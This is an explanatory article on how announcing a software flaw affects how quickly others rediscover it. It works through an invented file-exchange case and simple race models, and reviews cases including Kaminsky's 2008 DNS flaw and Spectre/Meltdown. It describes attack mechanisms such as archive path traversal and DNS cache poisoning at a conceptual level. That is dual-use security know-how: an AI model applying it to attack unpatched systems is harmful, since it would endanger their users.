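# How publicly disclosing a vulnerability or dangerous technique affects how quickly others work on it

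## What is announced when a flaw is disclosed, and what is held back?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, hardware or a protocol that lets someone do what the design forbids, such as read another customer's files or take control of the machine. Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about such a mistake, whether the company that can repair it, the people who use the product, or everyone. Attackers can break in using the same information that defenders need to protect themselves, which *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) calls a dual effect. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, describes how someone who has found a flaw asks what to do with the information and whom else to tell, and keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

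### One flaw, from discovery to the last update

In an invented example, a company sells a program called Porter that hospitals and law firms use to exchange large files over the internet. When a user uploads a compressed archive, Porter unpacks it into that user's folder. On 3 March a freelance researcher notices that Porter never checks the names of the files inside the archive. If a name contains the symbols for "go up one folder", Porter writes the file outside the user's folder. Anyone with an account could use this to place a file among the programs that the server runs and take over the server.

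There are many researchers like her. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report, and Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. Criminals and intelligence services also search for vulnerabilities, but they don't publish credits.

On the day she discovers it, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists yet, in this case because the vendor (the company that makes the product) does not know about it. Mosk uses the term more narrowly, only for flaws that attackers are already using when the public first hears of them. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that respond to attacks, notes in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that people also use it for publishing a flaw without waiting for a fix. Attackers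 can keep a zero-day secret for a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a 2012 study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average.

To confirm the flaw, the researcher builds an archive that puts a harmless text file where it should not go. This is a proof of concept, code that shows that a vulnerability is real without being a finished attack. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, here an archive that plants a program and gives its sender control of the server. Exploitation is the use of an exploit against a real victim, and record-keepers easily confuse it with the exploit itself. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, discovered that one of their data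 feeds had logged the publication of exploits as exploitation. The error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

On 5 March she reports the flaw to the vendor privately. An ideal report contains a minimal proof of concept, a written explanation and an assessment of the possible damage, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by security agencies from four countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The vendor's staff reproduce the problem within a week and rank it above their other work. They and the researcher agree to keep the details private until 20 May, a period called an embargo. Many researchers allow 90 days, a limit best known from Google's Project Zero, as the security company PortSwigger reported in *Best practice playbook expanded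 to include clear comms*. An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. Somebody else may find the same flaw in the meantime, so CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk.

The vendor's developers write a fix, or patch, that rejects any file name pointing outside the user's folder. They look for the same mistake elsewhere in Porter, and the researcher confirms that her archive no longer works. On 20 May the company releases version 4.2 with an advisory, a short notice that gives the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. Three weeks later the researcher publishes a full explanation on her website, including the proof of concept.

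Vendors usually fix a flaw before it is disclosed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports this order for 77.56% of the cases in its sample, with a mean of 16.63 days between a vendor's fix and the vendor's own announcement. In seven cases the vendor announced the flaw first and took another 39.96 days on average to fix it. Fix and disclosure can also come much closer together, as they did for the first of the 2021 flaws in Log4j, a logging component used in a great deal of other software, where they were hours apart.

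Nothing changes for Porter's users until they install version 4.2. One hospital does so the same night. A law firm waits for its maintenance weekend in August. The last copy of the old version runs inside a document scanner whose owner does not know the scanner contains Porter, and that copy remains in use until the scanner breaks two years later. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users, and its length depends heavily on the kind of product. According to CERT/CC, providers of online services can often fix the product for most customers quickly, whereas buyers of traditional software have to act themselves, and some connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement. Users also delay, according to FIRST, because they fear that an update will break something, need time to test it, or do not know which components their systems contain.

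CERT/CC's guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides a vulnerability's history into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Outsiders see very little of what happens before public awareness. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected the open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them and a patch for 15.7%, but they couldn't find the date the vendor received a report for any of them. Studies of disclosure's effects that rely on public records therefore mostly cover the later phases.

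### The ladder of disclosure

The 20 May advisory gave Porter's users a product name, a severity and a patch, but left the explanation for June. The vendor and the researcher could have published less or more. Disclosures can be ranked by how much they reveal, from the fact that a flaw exists to a program that exploits it.

| What is public | In the invented case | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
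|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | "A popular file-exchange program has a serious hole" | Put staff on standby | Expect that a search somewhere in this field will succeed |
| Which product has it | "Porter needs an urgent update on 20 May" | Find the servers that run Porter, plan the update, perhaps disconnect them | Choose Porter as the program to examine |
| What kind of flaw it is | "Porter unpacks archives unsafely" | Switch off archive uploads, watch for strange ones | Search one function for one sort of mistake |
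| The patch | Version 4.2 | Close the hole | Compare the old and new versions and see what changed |
| A technical description | The researcher's article about file names | Check that the fix is complete, write detection rules | Skip the search and build an exploit from the explanation |
| A working exploit | An archive that takes over the server | Test their own servers and alarms | Attack everyone who has not updated, without understanding the flaw |

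Defenders and attackers do not benefit equally as more about a flaw is disclosed. Ordinary customers get most of their benefit from the patch, since they have only stopgaps before it and the detail published afterwards mainly helps specialists. Attackers gain something from each further disclosure, and the skill an attack requires keeps falling. News that a flaw exists mainly helps people who could have found it anyway, given time and a reason to look, while a working exploit also helps people who never could have found it.

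Announcements made before a patch is released are contentious. CERT/CC cautions that a public warning without a specific remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one is available. FIRST considers some of these announcements useful, particularly advance notices that name a product and a date without hinting at how the flaw works. Recipients can use them to identify affected machines, assign staff and prepare tests. Oracle publishes such a notice five days before each quarterly batch of fixes.

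The steps can also come out of order. A patch is public once the vendor ships it, even if the vendor hasn't announced the flaw. When the announcement comes an average of 16.63 days after the fix, anyone can use that time to compare the two versions. Some vendors never mention the flaw at all. CISA and its partners advise against these silent fixes because users are far less likely to install them widely than fixes with a clear description. FIRST also reminds vendors that a published fix can disclose the same vulnerability in other companies' components. If a competitor of Porter unpacks archives with the same borrowed code, version 4.2 exposes the competitor's customers while they have no patch to install.

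In coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes later. Full disclosure means publishing all the details to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. Partial disclosure means announcing a flaw and describing its importance or general nature while withholding the details. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also covers cases where the finder tells nobody or the vendor tells only its own customers. The categories overlap in practice, because a researcher can report a flaw privately and announce its existence on the same day. FIRST cites an internet survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% followed full disclosure.

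### Data, ideas and attention

The difference between the top and the bottom of the ladder also matters outside software. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The research group Convergence Analysis points out in a summary of the paper that the harm may never occur, and that it need not fall on the person who learns the information.

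A data hazard comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The exploit for Porter is a data hazard, and so is the patch, although the vendor publishes it to protect people. A technical description is also a data hazard if it is exact enough to work from.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can create risk even without detailed information. Bostrom writes that the general idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and that sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will do it. Announcing that a flaw exists, or that it is in the unpacking of archives, discloses an idea in this sense.

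An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom imagines a country that focuses its public discussion on defence against viral attacks, which suggests to an adversary that viral weapons are promising. This hazard isn't confined to one step of the ladder. Naming the product works largely by drawing attention, since everyone knew that Porter existed and lacked only a reason to examine it, but a new article about an old exploit can have the same effect.

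Attention also prompts defenders to investigate. FIRST describes httpoxy, a flaw in the way many web servers pass requests to other programs. It was first discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times over the years, but nobody investigated how many similar products shared it. After an exploit turned up in real use in 2016, a wide investigation followed, and the flaw received 14 separate entries in CVE, the standard register of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

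Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom argues that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper is a typology of these harms, and he explicitly leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness.

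### An exploit announced and withheld

In another version of the invented story, the researcher writes on social media on 6 March, one day after her report, that she can take over any Porter server and will explain how in June. She keeps the exploit and the explanation on her own computer. Hospitals that can do without Porter may disconnect it, and the vendor has a strong reason to hurry. But other people with her skills now have a particular reason to examine Porter, which they didn't have a week earlier. Announcing an exploit without releasing it keeps the method private but may still bring more people to look for it.

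CERT/CC's advice in *Disclosure Timing* is "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person can find a vulnerability knowing only which feature of a product has it, and rumours attract people with those skills, some of whom don't have users' interests in mind. CERT/CC has decades of cases behind this judgement but gives no figures for it. Some respected researchers have chosen otherwise. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky announced a flaw in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, but held back the details while users installed the fixes. Whether such an announcement does more good than harm depends on how many more people start searching, how much work it saves them, and how many defenders act on the warning before a searcher succeeds.

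## Why would knowing that a flaw exists help others find it?

The researcher's post of 6 March claims that she can take over any Porter server. Anyone who might look for the same flaw now knows that there is one to find and roughly where to look. The post also leads more people to search and gives them a reason to finish before somebody else does.

### Certainty and direction

Someone who examines a program for flaws can't tell in advance whether it contains one worth finding, and after enough fruitless weeks it makes sense to give up. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms in this position. The discovery they are after is either possible, in which case each firm succeeds at a constant rate H, or impossible, in which case neither ever will. Both firms start with the same belief p that it is possible. As long as each firm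 would publish a success at once, silence is bad news, and after a time t without any success the belief has fallen to

p·exp(−2Ht) / (p·exp(−2Ht) + 1 − p).

Suppose two firms start with even odds that a flaw exists, and each would find an existing flaw at a made-up rate of 0.1 a month. After ten months without success, both put the chance that it exists at about 12%. Searching costs money, so each firm stops once the expected gain from continuing no longer covers the cost. A published success immediately raises their estimate to 100%.

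Publishing in this model also gives the rival the solution, which a bare announcement does not. An earlier model by Choi, which Song and Zhao discuss, is closer to the Porter post. In it, each firm automatically learns when its rival succeeds, and the news helps the firm still working because it suggests that the task is not very hard. Song and Zhao add that a firm that succeeds late will keep quiet, hoping that its competitor is about to quit. A criminal with a private exploit has the same reason to keep quiet. A vendor still working on a fix also benefits when other searchers get discouraged, and it loses that advantage if it announces the flaw.

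Learning that a flaw exists matters more when people had thought it unlikely. Few experts doubt that a large, hastily written program has a serious flaw somewhere. If they already put the chance at 90%, an announcement raises the expected return on a month's search by about a ninth. For a design that specialists have checked for twenty years, they might put the chance at 5%, and the same announcement would multiply the expected return by twenty.

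Knowing where to look can save a searcher more work than knowing that a flaw exists. If Porter had 40 components, each took a week to examine and one contained the flaw, a searcher who went through them in random order would need about 20 weeks on average. A searcher who knew which component to examine would need one week. The post of 6 March describes the result, a complete takeover, without naming the component. A skilled reader can therefore skip every part of the program that could not lead to a takeover.

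Disclosing a flaw can lead researchers to search the code around it, as happened with React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. In December 2025 its developers released a fix for a critical flaw in its server components that let attackers run their own code on a server. According to Security Boulevard's *React Fixes Two New RSC Flaws as Security Teams Deal with React2Shell* (2025), researchers testing the patches found two more flaws within about a week. One could knock a service offline and the other could expose source code. The React team (2025) said that researchers across the industry commonly respond to a critical disclosure by examining nearby code and looking for ways around the first fix. Because these researchers had a patch to study, the case provides little evidence of how far they would have got with an announcement alone. It also doesn't show how much the narrower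 search helped and how much came from having more people at work.

### More searchers, in more of a hurry

Science offers better measurements of who joins a search and how fast they work, because scientists also compete to be first and leave dated records. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. They estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations predicted from facts known before the work began. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to attract competing teams than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the high-potential proteins more than two months sooner, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

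Promising proteins might also differ in other ways, such as being harder to solve. Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, which changed the result little. They also looked separately at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover many proteins rather than to publish first. The link between potential and poor quality was weaker in those groups, as one would expect if racing caused it. In an experiment with 309 structural biologists, those told that their imaginary project would suit a top journal put the chance of a rival team at 72%, against 57% for those told that it would suit a middling one. In a second question, scientists expected to take 11 months to finish if told that they probably had a rival, and 17 months if told that they probably did not.

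The first of these effects depends on researchers agreeing about which projects are promising. Hill and Stein suggest that this holds in fields with a clear map of unsolved problems, and less so in fields without one. Most vulnerability research looks like the second kind, since nobody has a list of the undiscovered flaws in Porter. From an announcement, researchers learn that one such flaw exists and how valuable it is. The announcement may therefore attract them more strongly than the protein figures suggest, although nobody has measured this for software with a comparable method.

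*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) models why researchers hurry after a publicly known event, such as a pioneering discovery, opens a field. Each researcher has a breakthrough at a random moment, keeps it secret, and decides how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work but gives an unseen rival time to publish first. Everyone waits equally long if breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, but if they arrive more and more often, those who succeed later wait less, and in the extreme case they publish as soon as they have a breakthrough.

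Someone who rediscovers the Porter flaw after 6 March faces much the same choice. She could spend a month making her exploit reliable and her explanation clear, or publish a rough version tonight because a hundred other people have read the same post. The rough version is attractive when only the first person gets the bounty or public credit. A criminal races against the vendor instead, because his exploit loses most of its value when users install the fix. In both cases the race mainly shortens the time between finding the flaw and using or publishing it. It shortens the search itself only if people also work longer hours.

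### The people who stop

An announcement also leads some people to stop looking. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, describes how news of a competitor's progress reduces doubt about whether a project can succeed but also discourages those who have fallen behind. A researcher who has spent three weeks looking for a flaw in a program may read that someone else has found one, conclude that the credit is gone, and switch to another program.

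The size of this effect is uncertain. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank in which a second team had already deposited its result when a competitor's came out. The second team became 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish, a 20% rise in the chance of abandoning the project. Its paper received 21% fewer citations, which left it with about 44% of the two papers' total. Scientists overestimate both the harm and the risk of being beaten. The 822 surveyed expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations, and put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the archive. People decide whether to hurry or quit based on what they believe, so both reactions may be stronger than the real stakes justify.

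The teams in those races had already finished their work and had little to gain from stopping. A vulnerability researcher who has barely begun loses much less by dropping the project. But when an announcement withholds the details, others can still earn some of the credit by publishing the first full explanation.

Other researchers hold back out of courtesy. They know the vendor needs time, so they either leave Porter alone or report what they find privately. Most researchers who answered the survey cited by FIRST favoured coordinated disclosure, so this group could be large. But credit and courtesy mainly restrain people who would have reported the flaw anyway. They hardly restrain criminals, though a criminal may lose interest because an exploit is worth less to him when a fix is on the way. Counting everyone who reads the post, or everyone who gives up, can therefore be misleading, because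 the searchers who matter most for the safety of Porter's users are the hostile ones and anyone who would publish a working method before the fix.

### A simple model of the search

Let n be the number of hostile searchers and r the rate at which each finds the flaw. A rate of 0.02 a month means roughly a 2% chance in any month. The chance that a given searcher has still found nothing after a time t is exp(−rt). If the searchers work independently, the chance that none of them has found it is exp(−nrt), so the chance that at least one has it by time t is

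1 − exp(−nrt).

Economists have long modeled research races by assuming that past effort does not change the chance of success today. Song and Zhao trace this approach to Loury, and Hill and Stein call such models memoryless.

The figures in this example are invented; real ones would have to come from evidence on how often two parties find the same flaw independently. Before the post, five hostile searchers happen to be examining Porter, and each finds flaws like this one at a rate of 0.002 a month. Over a three-month embargo, the expected number of discoveries, nrt, is 5 × 0.002 × 3 = 0.03, so the chance that one of them finds the flaw is 3%. After the post there are 100 searchers, and because they know that the flaw exists and what it does, each has a rate of 0.02 a month. Their combined rate is 2 a month. By 19 March, 13 days after the post, the chance that at least one of them has found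 the flaw is about 58%.

The number of searchers rose by a factor of 20 and the rate of each by a factor of 10. Neither change would have done much in 13 days without the other:

| Hostile searchers | Rate of each, per month | Chance that one has the flaw within 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 58% |

A post saying that a flaw exists draws more people to look for it and raises each person's chance of finding it. These two effects multiply, so a single sentence with no technical content can cut the expected wait until someone else finds the flaw from years to weeks.

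### When a warning protects more than it exposes

Defenders also react to the post, and the model needs a second clock for them. Write h for the total rate of hostile discovery, which equals nr, and m for the rate at which protection reaches a typical user, whether through a patch or because the user disconnects Porter. If m is 0.2 a month, protection takes five months on average. With two such clocks running, the chance that the attackers' clock rings first is

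h / (h + m).

The chance that attackers come first depends only on the ratio of h to m. An announcement raises that chance if it multiplies h by a larger factor than it does m, lowers it if the factor for m is larger, and leaves it unchanged if the factors are equal.

Suppose that without an announcement h is 0.01, as in the example above, and m is 0.2. The chance that attackers come first is then 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%. Now suppose that the post brings in few attackers, only doubling h to 0.02, while worried hospitals disconnect Porter and the vendor prioritizes the fix, so that protection takes one month on average instead of five (m = 1). In this case the announcement helps, because it lowers the chance to 0.02/1.02, or 2%.

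Suppose instead that the post draws the crowd of 100, so that h is 2. The defenders still react five times faster than they would have without the warning, but the chance that attackers come first is now 2/3, or 67%. To break even, the defenders would have had to speed up by a factor of 200, protecting the typical user within 18 hours.

The effect of an announcement therefore depends heavily on how many attackers were already looking. If there were almost none, the attention can multiply the search a hundredfold, and few vendors can speed up a repair by that much. The search grows proportionally less for a famous product that many attackers already study. If h was 2 to begin with and the announcement raises it to 2.5, the same fivefold improvement in protection lowers the attackers' chance from 91% to 71%.

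The chance that attackers come first is also a crude measure of harm, because a lead of an hour counts the same as a lead of a year. In this model, the average time that an attacker has the flaw while the user is unprotected is that chance multiplied by 1/m. If an announcement raises h tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, and m fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, the chance that attackers come first nearly doubles, from 4.8% to 9.1%. But the average exposure falls from about seven days to less than three, because users no longer wait months for protection. Someone worried about long campaigns of theft might therefore welcome the announcement, even though someone who fears a single catastrophic break-in might reject it.

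### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that no attacker has the flaw yet. If one already does, further discovery changes little for that attacker's victims, and their safety depends on m alone. Staying silent doesn't protect them, but a warning that makes users disconnect Porter a week sooner protects those users for that week. A researcher usually can't tell whether an attacker already has the flaw. The more likely she thinks it is, the stronger her case for warning people early.

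Searchers also differ enormously in skill. One specialist with a discovery rate of 1 a month contributes as much to h as 500 of the original searchers. A post that attracts a single intelligence service may therefore raise h far more than one that attracts a thousand beginners. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when two rivals have constant but unequal rates of discovery, the slower one always publishes after less development because it fears being beaten by the faster one. So the first public exploit after an announcement may well be a rough one from a weaker searcher.

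The rates also change over time. A searcher who checks Porter's components one by one gets closer with each failure, which a memoryless model ignores. Others lose interest when they find nothing. In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) study races in which results arrive some time after the investment that produced them. They find that competitors alternate between reducing their investment and stopping it completely. Interest in a flaw might similarly rise and fall, surging after the post and again when the patch appears.

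Assuming a constant m overstates how well defenders are protected at first, because users who cannot disconnect Porter get no protection until the vendor has a fix. If that takes at least a month and h is 2, attackers have at least an 86% chance of finding the flaw before any of these users can protect themselves, however fast everybody installs the update afterwards.

Once the fix exists, the patch gap differs from user to user. A hospital that updates within a day on average has an update rate m of about 30 a month, so even the crowd of 100 attackers finds the flaw before the hospital updates only 6% of the time. For a law firm that takes two and a half months, the figure is 83%. For the forgotten document scanner, m is close to zero, so the attackers almost always find the flaw before it is updated. The same post can make the hospital safer, because the hospital prepares for the update,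 and leave the scanner's owner worse off. An average over all three would hide this difference.

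## What happened when researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details?

Dan Kaminsky's 2008 announcement of a severe flaw in the domain name system (DNS) was much like the Porter post, and the people involved left enough dated records to follow events almost day by day. On 8 July he asked everyone to install a fix that was available that day. He planned to withhold the details until a conference talk on 6 August, but they came out on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement.

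### An old attack without the waiting

When someone types a web address, their computer requests the matching numeric address from a name server called a resolver, usually run by their internet provider. The resolver queries other servers until one returns the address, passes it on, and keeps a copy in its cache for later requests. In cache poisoning, an attacker sends the resolver a forged answer that arrives before the real one. The resolver stores the forgery and then sends every customer who requests, say, a bank's website to the attacker's machine.

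*The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (MIT Technology Review, 2008) describes two obstacles that used to make this difficult. Each question carries a random transaction ID, one of about 65,000 numbers, and the resolver ignores any answer with the wrong ID. The resolver also stores the genuine answer for a set period, its "time to live", and doesn't ask again until that period ends. An attacker who fails to get a matching forgery in before the genuine answer may therefore have to wait a day to try again. If he can send 100 forged answers before the real one arrives (an invented figure), each attempt has a 0.15% chance of success, and at one attempt a day he needs about 450 days for an even chance.

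Kaminsky found that an attacker can skip the wait by making the resolver look up names that do not exist, such as 1.google.com and then 2.google.com. The resolver has no stored answer for these names, so each lookup starts a new race immediately. A false address for an invented name is useless by itself, but the forged answer can also carry records that redirect the real names in the same domain. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as 10 seconds.

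### Ninety-nine days of silence

Dan Kaminsky found the DNS flaw early in 2008 while looking for a faster way to deliver video. He telephoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software, and explained it in 20 seconds. Vixie asked him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. On 31 March, 16 experts and vendors met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. O'Connor (2008) writes in *DNS an example of ecosystem partnerships* that Microsoft held the meeting right after a major security conference so that the right people could attend. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet we have a problem* recounts that Vixie had told most of them just to get on a flight, and many still did not know why when they arrived.

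The flaw was in the design of DNS, so competing products shared it. The group agreed that resolvers should send each question from a randomly chosen port, a number that computers use to tell their conversations apart. A forged answer would then have to match both the port and the transaction ID. Based on figures in *Responsible Disclosure*, a CERT case study (Faber, 2008), this cut the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) to about 1 in a billion (2³⁰). The attacker with 100 forgeries per race would need about 7 million races for an even chance of success, instead of 450.

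The group also liked this fix because it hid the flaw. Anyone who compared the patched program with the old one would see only the switch to random ports, which makes every kind of forgery harder and so does not point to Kaminsky's trick in particular. He called the fix a sledgehammer in a post reprinted as CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration*. The vendors agreed to release their patches on the same day, so that none of them would expose the others' customers. CERT contacted about 150 vendors. It first asked, without saying why, which of them had written their own DNS software, and later sent technical details and the timetable. The flaw stayed secret for 99 days, from the March meeting to the announcement.

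### Thirteen days in July

On 8 July the vendors released their patches and Kaminsky held a press conference. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, and offered a place on stage with him at Defcon, a hacker conference in August, to anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately. In their summary for executives, the organisers of the disclosure called it "highly likely" that the vulnerability would become public within weeks (reproduced in Rich, 2008, *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS*).

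Many specialists doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano argued that if the fix was random ports, everybody already knew that DNS was weak, as Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008) records. Administrators complained that they could not judge whether the danger justified changing a system their whole organisation relied on, with a patch that did not work properly behind some corporate firewalls. Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek and another sceptic, Dino Dai Zovi, in a private call, which convinced them both but also meant that two more people knew the details.

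The German researcher Halvar Flake had not been part of that call. In *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), posted to a mailing list on 21 July, he guessed what the flaw was and said his guess was almost certainly wrong. He had been studying for an exam, had done almost no work on network protocols, and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS. In the attack he described, the attacker asks a resolver for a long series of unused names and forges an answer to each, with an extra record that redirects a real site.

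Flake had worked out the repeated races but not quite the rest of the attack. In his version, the attacker asked about names unrelated to the site being redirected, and modern resolvers reject an extra record about an unrelated domain. Kaminsky's attack used invented names within the victim's own domain, so resolvers accepted the extra record. The same day, a post on Matasano's blog, *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008), credited Flake with figuring out the flaw and then explained the complete attack, including this step. Within hours, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008) pointed out that Flake's version was close but incomplete and that Matasano had known the answer from Kaminsky's briefing.

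Matasano took the post down quickly, but news readers had already copied it. Ptacek then apologised publicly. Dagon (2008) wrote in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?* that Ptacek had drafted the text to publish in August and someone at the blog had published it by mistake. Dagon thought the apology made things worse, because attackers could now tell which of the many guesses on the internet was right.

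The first public exploit appeared two days later, on 23 July, in Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack programs for security testing. Two more followed on 24 July. Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July, a week before the planned talk. In one of the earliest, attackers took over some of AT&T's servers and showed users a fake Google home page with their own advertisements.

### The clues

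Flake knew from the start that the flaw was in DNS and concerned forged answers. The official advisories gave more detail. According to *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008), they already explained that the attacker has to get the target to look up names for him, forge the replies, and guess the values that make a reply acceptable. On the day of the announcement, Kaminsky also told reporters that 65,000 transaction IDs were not enough and that the patch drew extra randomness from the source port (Vamosi, 2008, *Researcher offers insight into DNS flaw*).

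The patch confirmed the type of attack but didn't identify the trick. Edge (2008), in *Partial disclosure*, says others worked out the vulnerability so quickly because the patch randomized ports. That is only partly convincing, because people had recommended random ports against forgery for years, and Ptacek concluded from the same patch that there was nothing new to find.

The claimed severity was itself a clue to the flaw. Specialists knew that the time to live normally limited an attacker to a few attempts. If Kaminsky could now take over name servers easily, he had probably found a way to make as many attempts as he liked, and looking for that is much easier than looking for any flaw in DNS. Vixie narrowed the search further in CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game*, where he answered sceptics by flatly denying that this was the same attack as any described before, which let everyone else rule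 out the known attacks.

### How far patching had got

Administrators had patched fewer than half of the world's resolvers when the details leaked. *List of vulnerable DNS resolvers* (Provos, 2008) reported that about 70% still used fixed or easily predicted ports on 22 July. Lendl and Kaplan found more than two thirds of resolvers in Austria unpatched, but these sent only about half of the queries because large providers had patched more of theirs. Among people who tested their systems on Kaminsky's site, the vulnerable share fell from 86% in the first days to 52% on 24 July, according to *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details* (Vamosi, 2008). These people had chosen to run a test, so they probably cared more about the flaw than most.

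Faber's data allow a rough estimate of how many extra servers the leak exposed. In one group of servers that he monitored, 62% were vulnerable at the start. The share fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points a week after that, then levelled off near 25% after a month. At that pace, about 45% were still vulnerable on 21 July. If the details had stayed secret until 6 August, perhaps another fifth of the servers would have been patched in time, but the last quarter would still have been exposed.

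Threatpost's *Partial disclosure, complete disagreement* suggests that publicity around the leak probably pushed some laggards to install the patch. If so, the effect was small in Austria, where the unpatched share had fallen only from 66% to 62% by 28 July (Lendl, 2008, *Patching Nameservers in Austria*). The decline among Faber's servers was also steady, with no sudden drop. The original announcement probably had more effect. Kaminsky had expected half of all servers to have the patch after a year, but about two thirds had it well before then, according to Kaminsky (2009), *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*.

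### Other secrets, kept and lost

Two more teams announced flaws that autumn while withholding the details, and a third did so in December. In September 2008, Robert Hansen (known as RSnake) and Jeremiah Grossman cancelled a conference talk on "clickjacking" after a vendor asked them for more time. In this attack, a malicious page hides another site's button under something harmless, so that a visitor who clicks on the harmless item activates the button. But the name suggested where to look, and Edge notes that the description of the cancelled talk was enough for others to reproduce the attack. After about three weeks, one of the two researchers published the details, while many affected products still had no fix.

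Robert E. Lee and Jack Louis then told interviewers that they could disable almost any machine connected to the internet through TCP, the protocol that carries most of its traffic. The press was covering the attack, which became known as Sockstress, by 3 October, and on 9 October a reader of Edge's article explained one part of it. An attacker's machine can open connections without keeping any record of them, while the victim has to reserve memory for each one and eventually runs out. This was far from a full reconstruction, because Lee and Louis had spoken of at least five separate problems. Vendors released coordinated fixes in September 2009.

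The third team, Alexander Sotirov and his colleagues, invited people to guess what they had found. They said in December that they had a working attack on a basic part of internet security and would present it at a German conference at the end of the month. They had forged the credentials of a certificate authority, one of the bodies that vouch for the identity of secure websites, by exploiting a known weakness in MD5, a method for reducing a file to a short fingerprint. Threatpost doesn't mention anyone who worked out the attack early, and it praises the team for warning browser makers and certificate authorities beforehand.

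Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they will need them, became known by accident before the details were published. Researchers reported them to chip makers in 2017 under an embargo that was to end on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and from 31 October anyone could read their patches, which separated the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs. The developers hurried the patches through, with a justification that seemed too minor for how much they slowed computers down. On 26 December an engineer at the chip maker AMD came close to naming the mechanism when he asked to exempt his company's processors because they did not make certain "speculative" memory references. The press reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January. The next day an outside researcher showed that he could read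 protected memory, and the companies published six days early.

| Case | First public hint | Public reconstruction | Time between them | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw | 8 July 2008 | 21 July 2008 | 13 days | The subject, the patch and the claimed severity; a firm that knew the secret completed the guess |
| Clickjacking | Mid-September 2008 | Early October 2008 | About 3 weeks | The name and the description of the cancelled talk |
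| Sockstress | By 3 October 2008 | 9 October 2008, one part only | 6 days or slightly more | Interviews with the finders |
| Forged certificate | December 2008 | None reported before the finders' own talk | Less than a month without a reported guess | – |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 31 October 2017 (patches), 26 December (AMD's explanation) | 3 January 2018 | 64 days from the patches, 8 from the explanation | Public Linux patches and the explanation attached to one of them |

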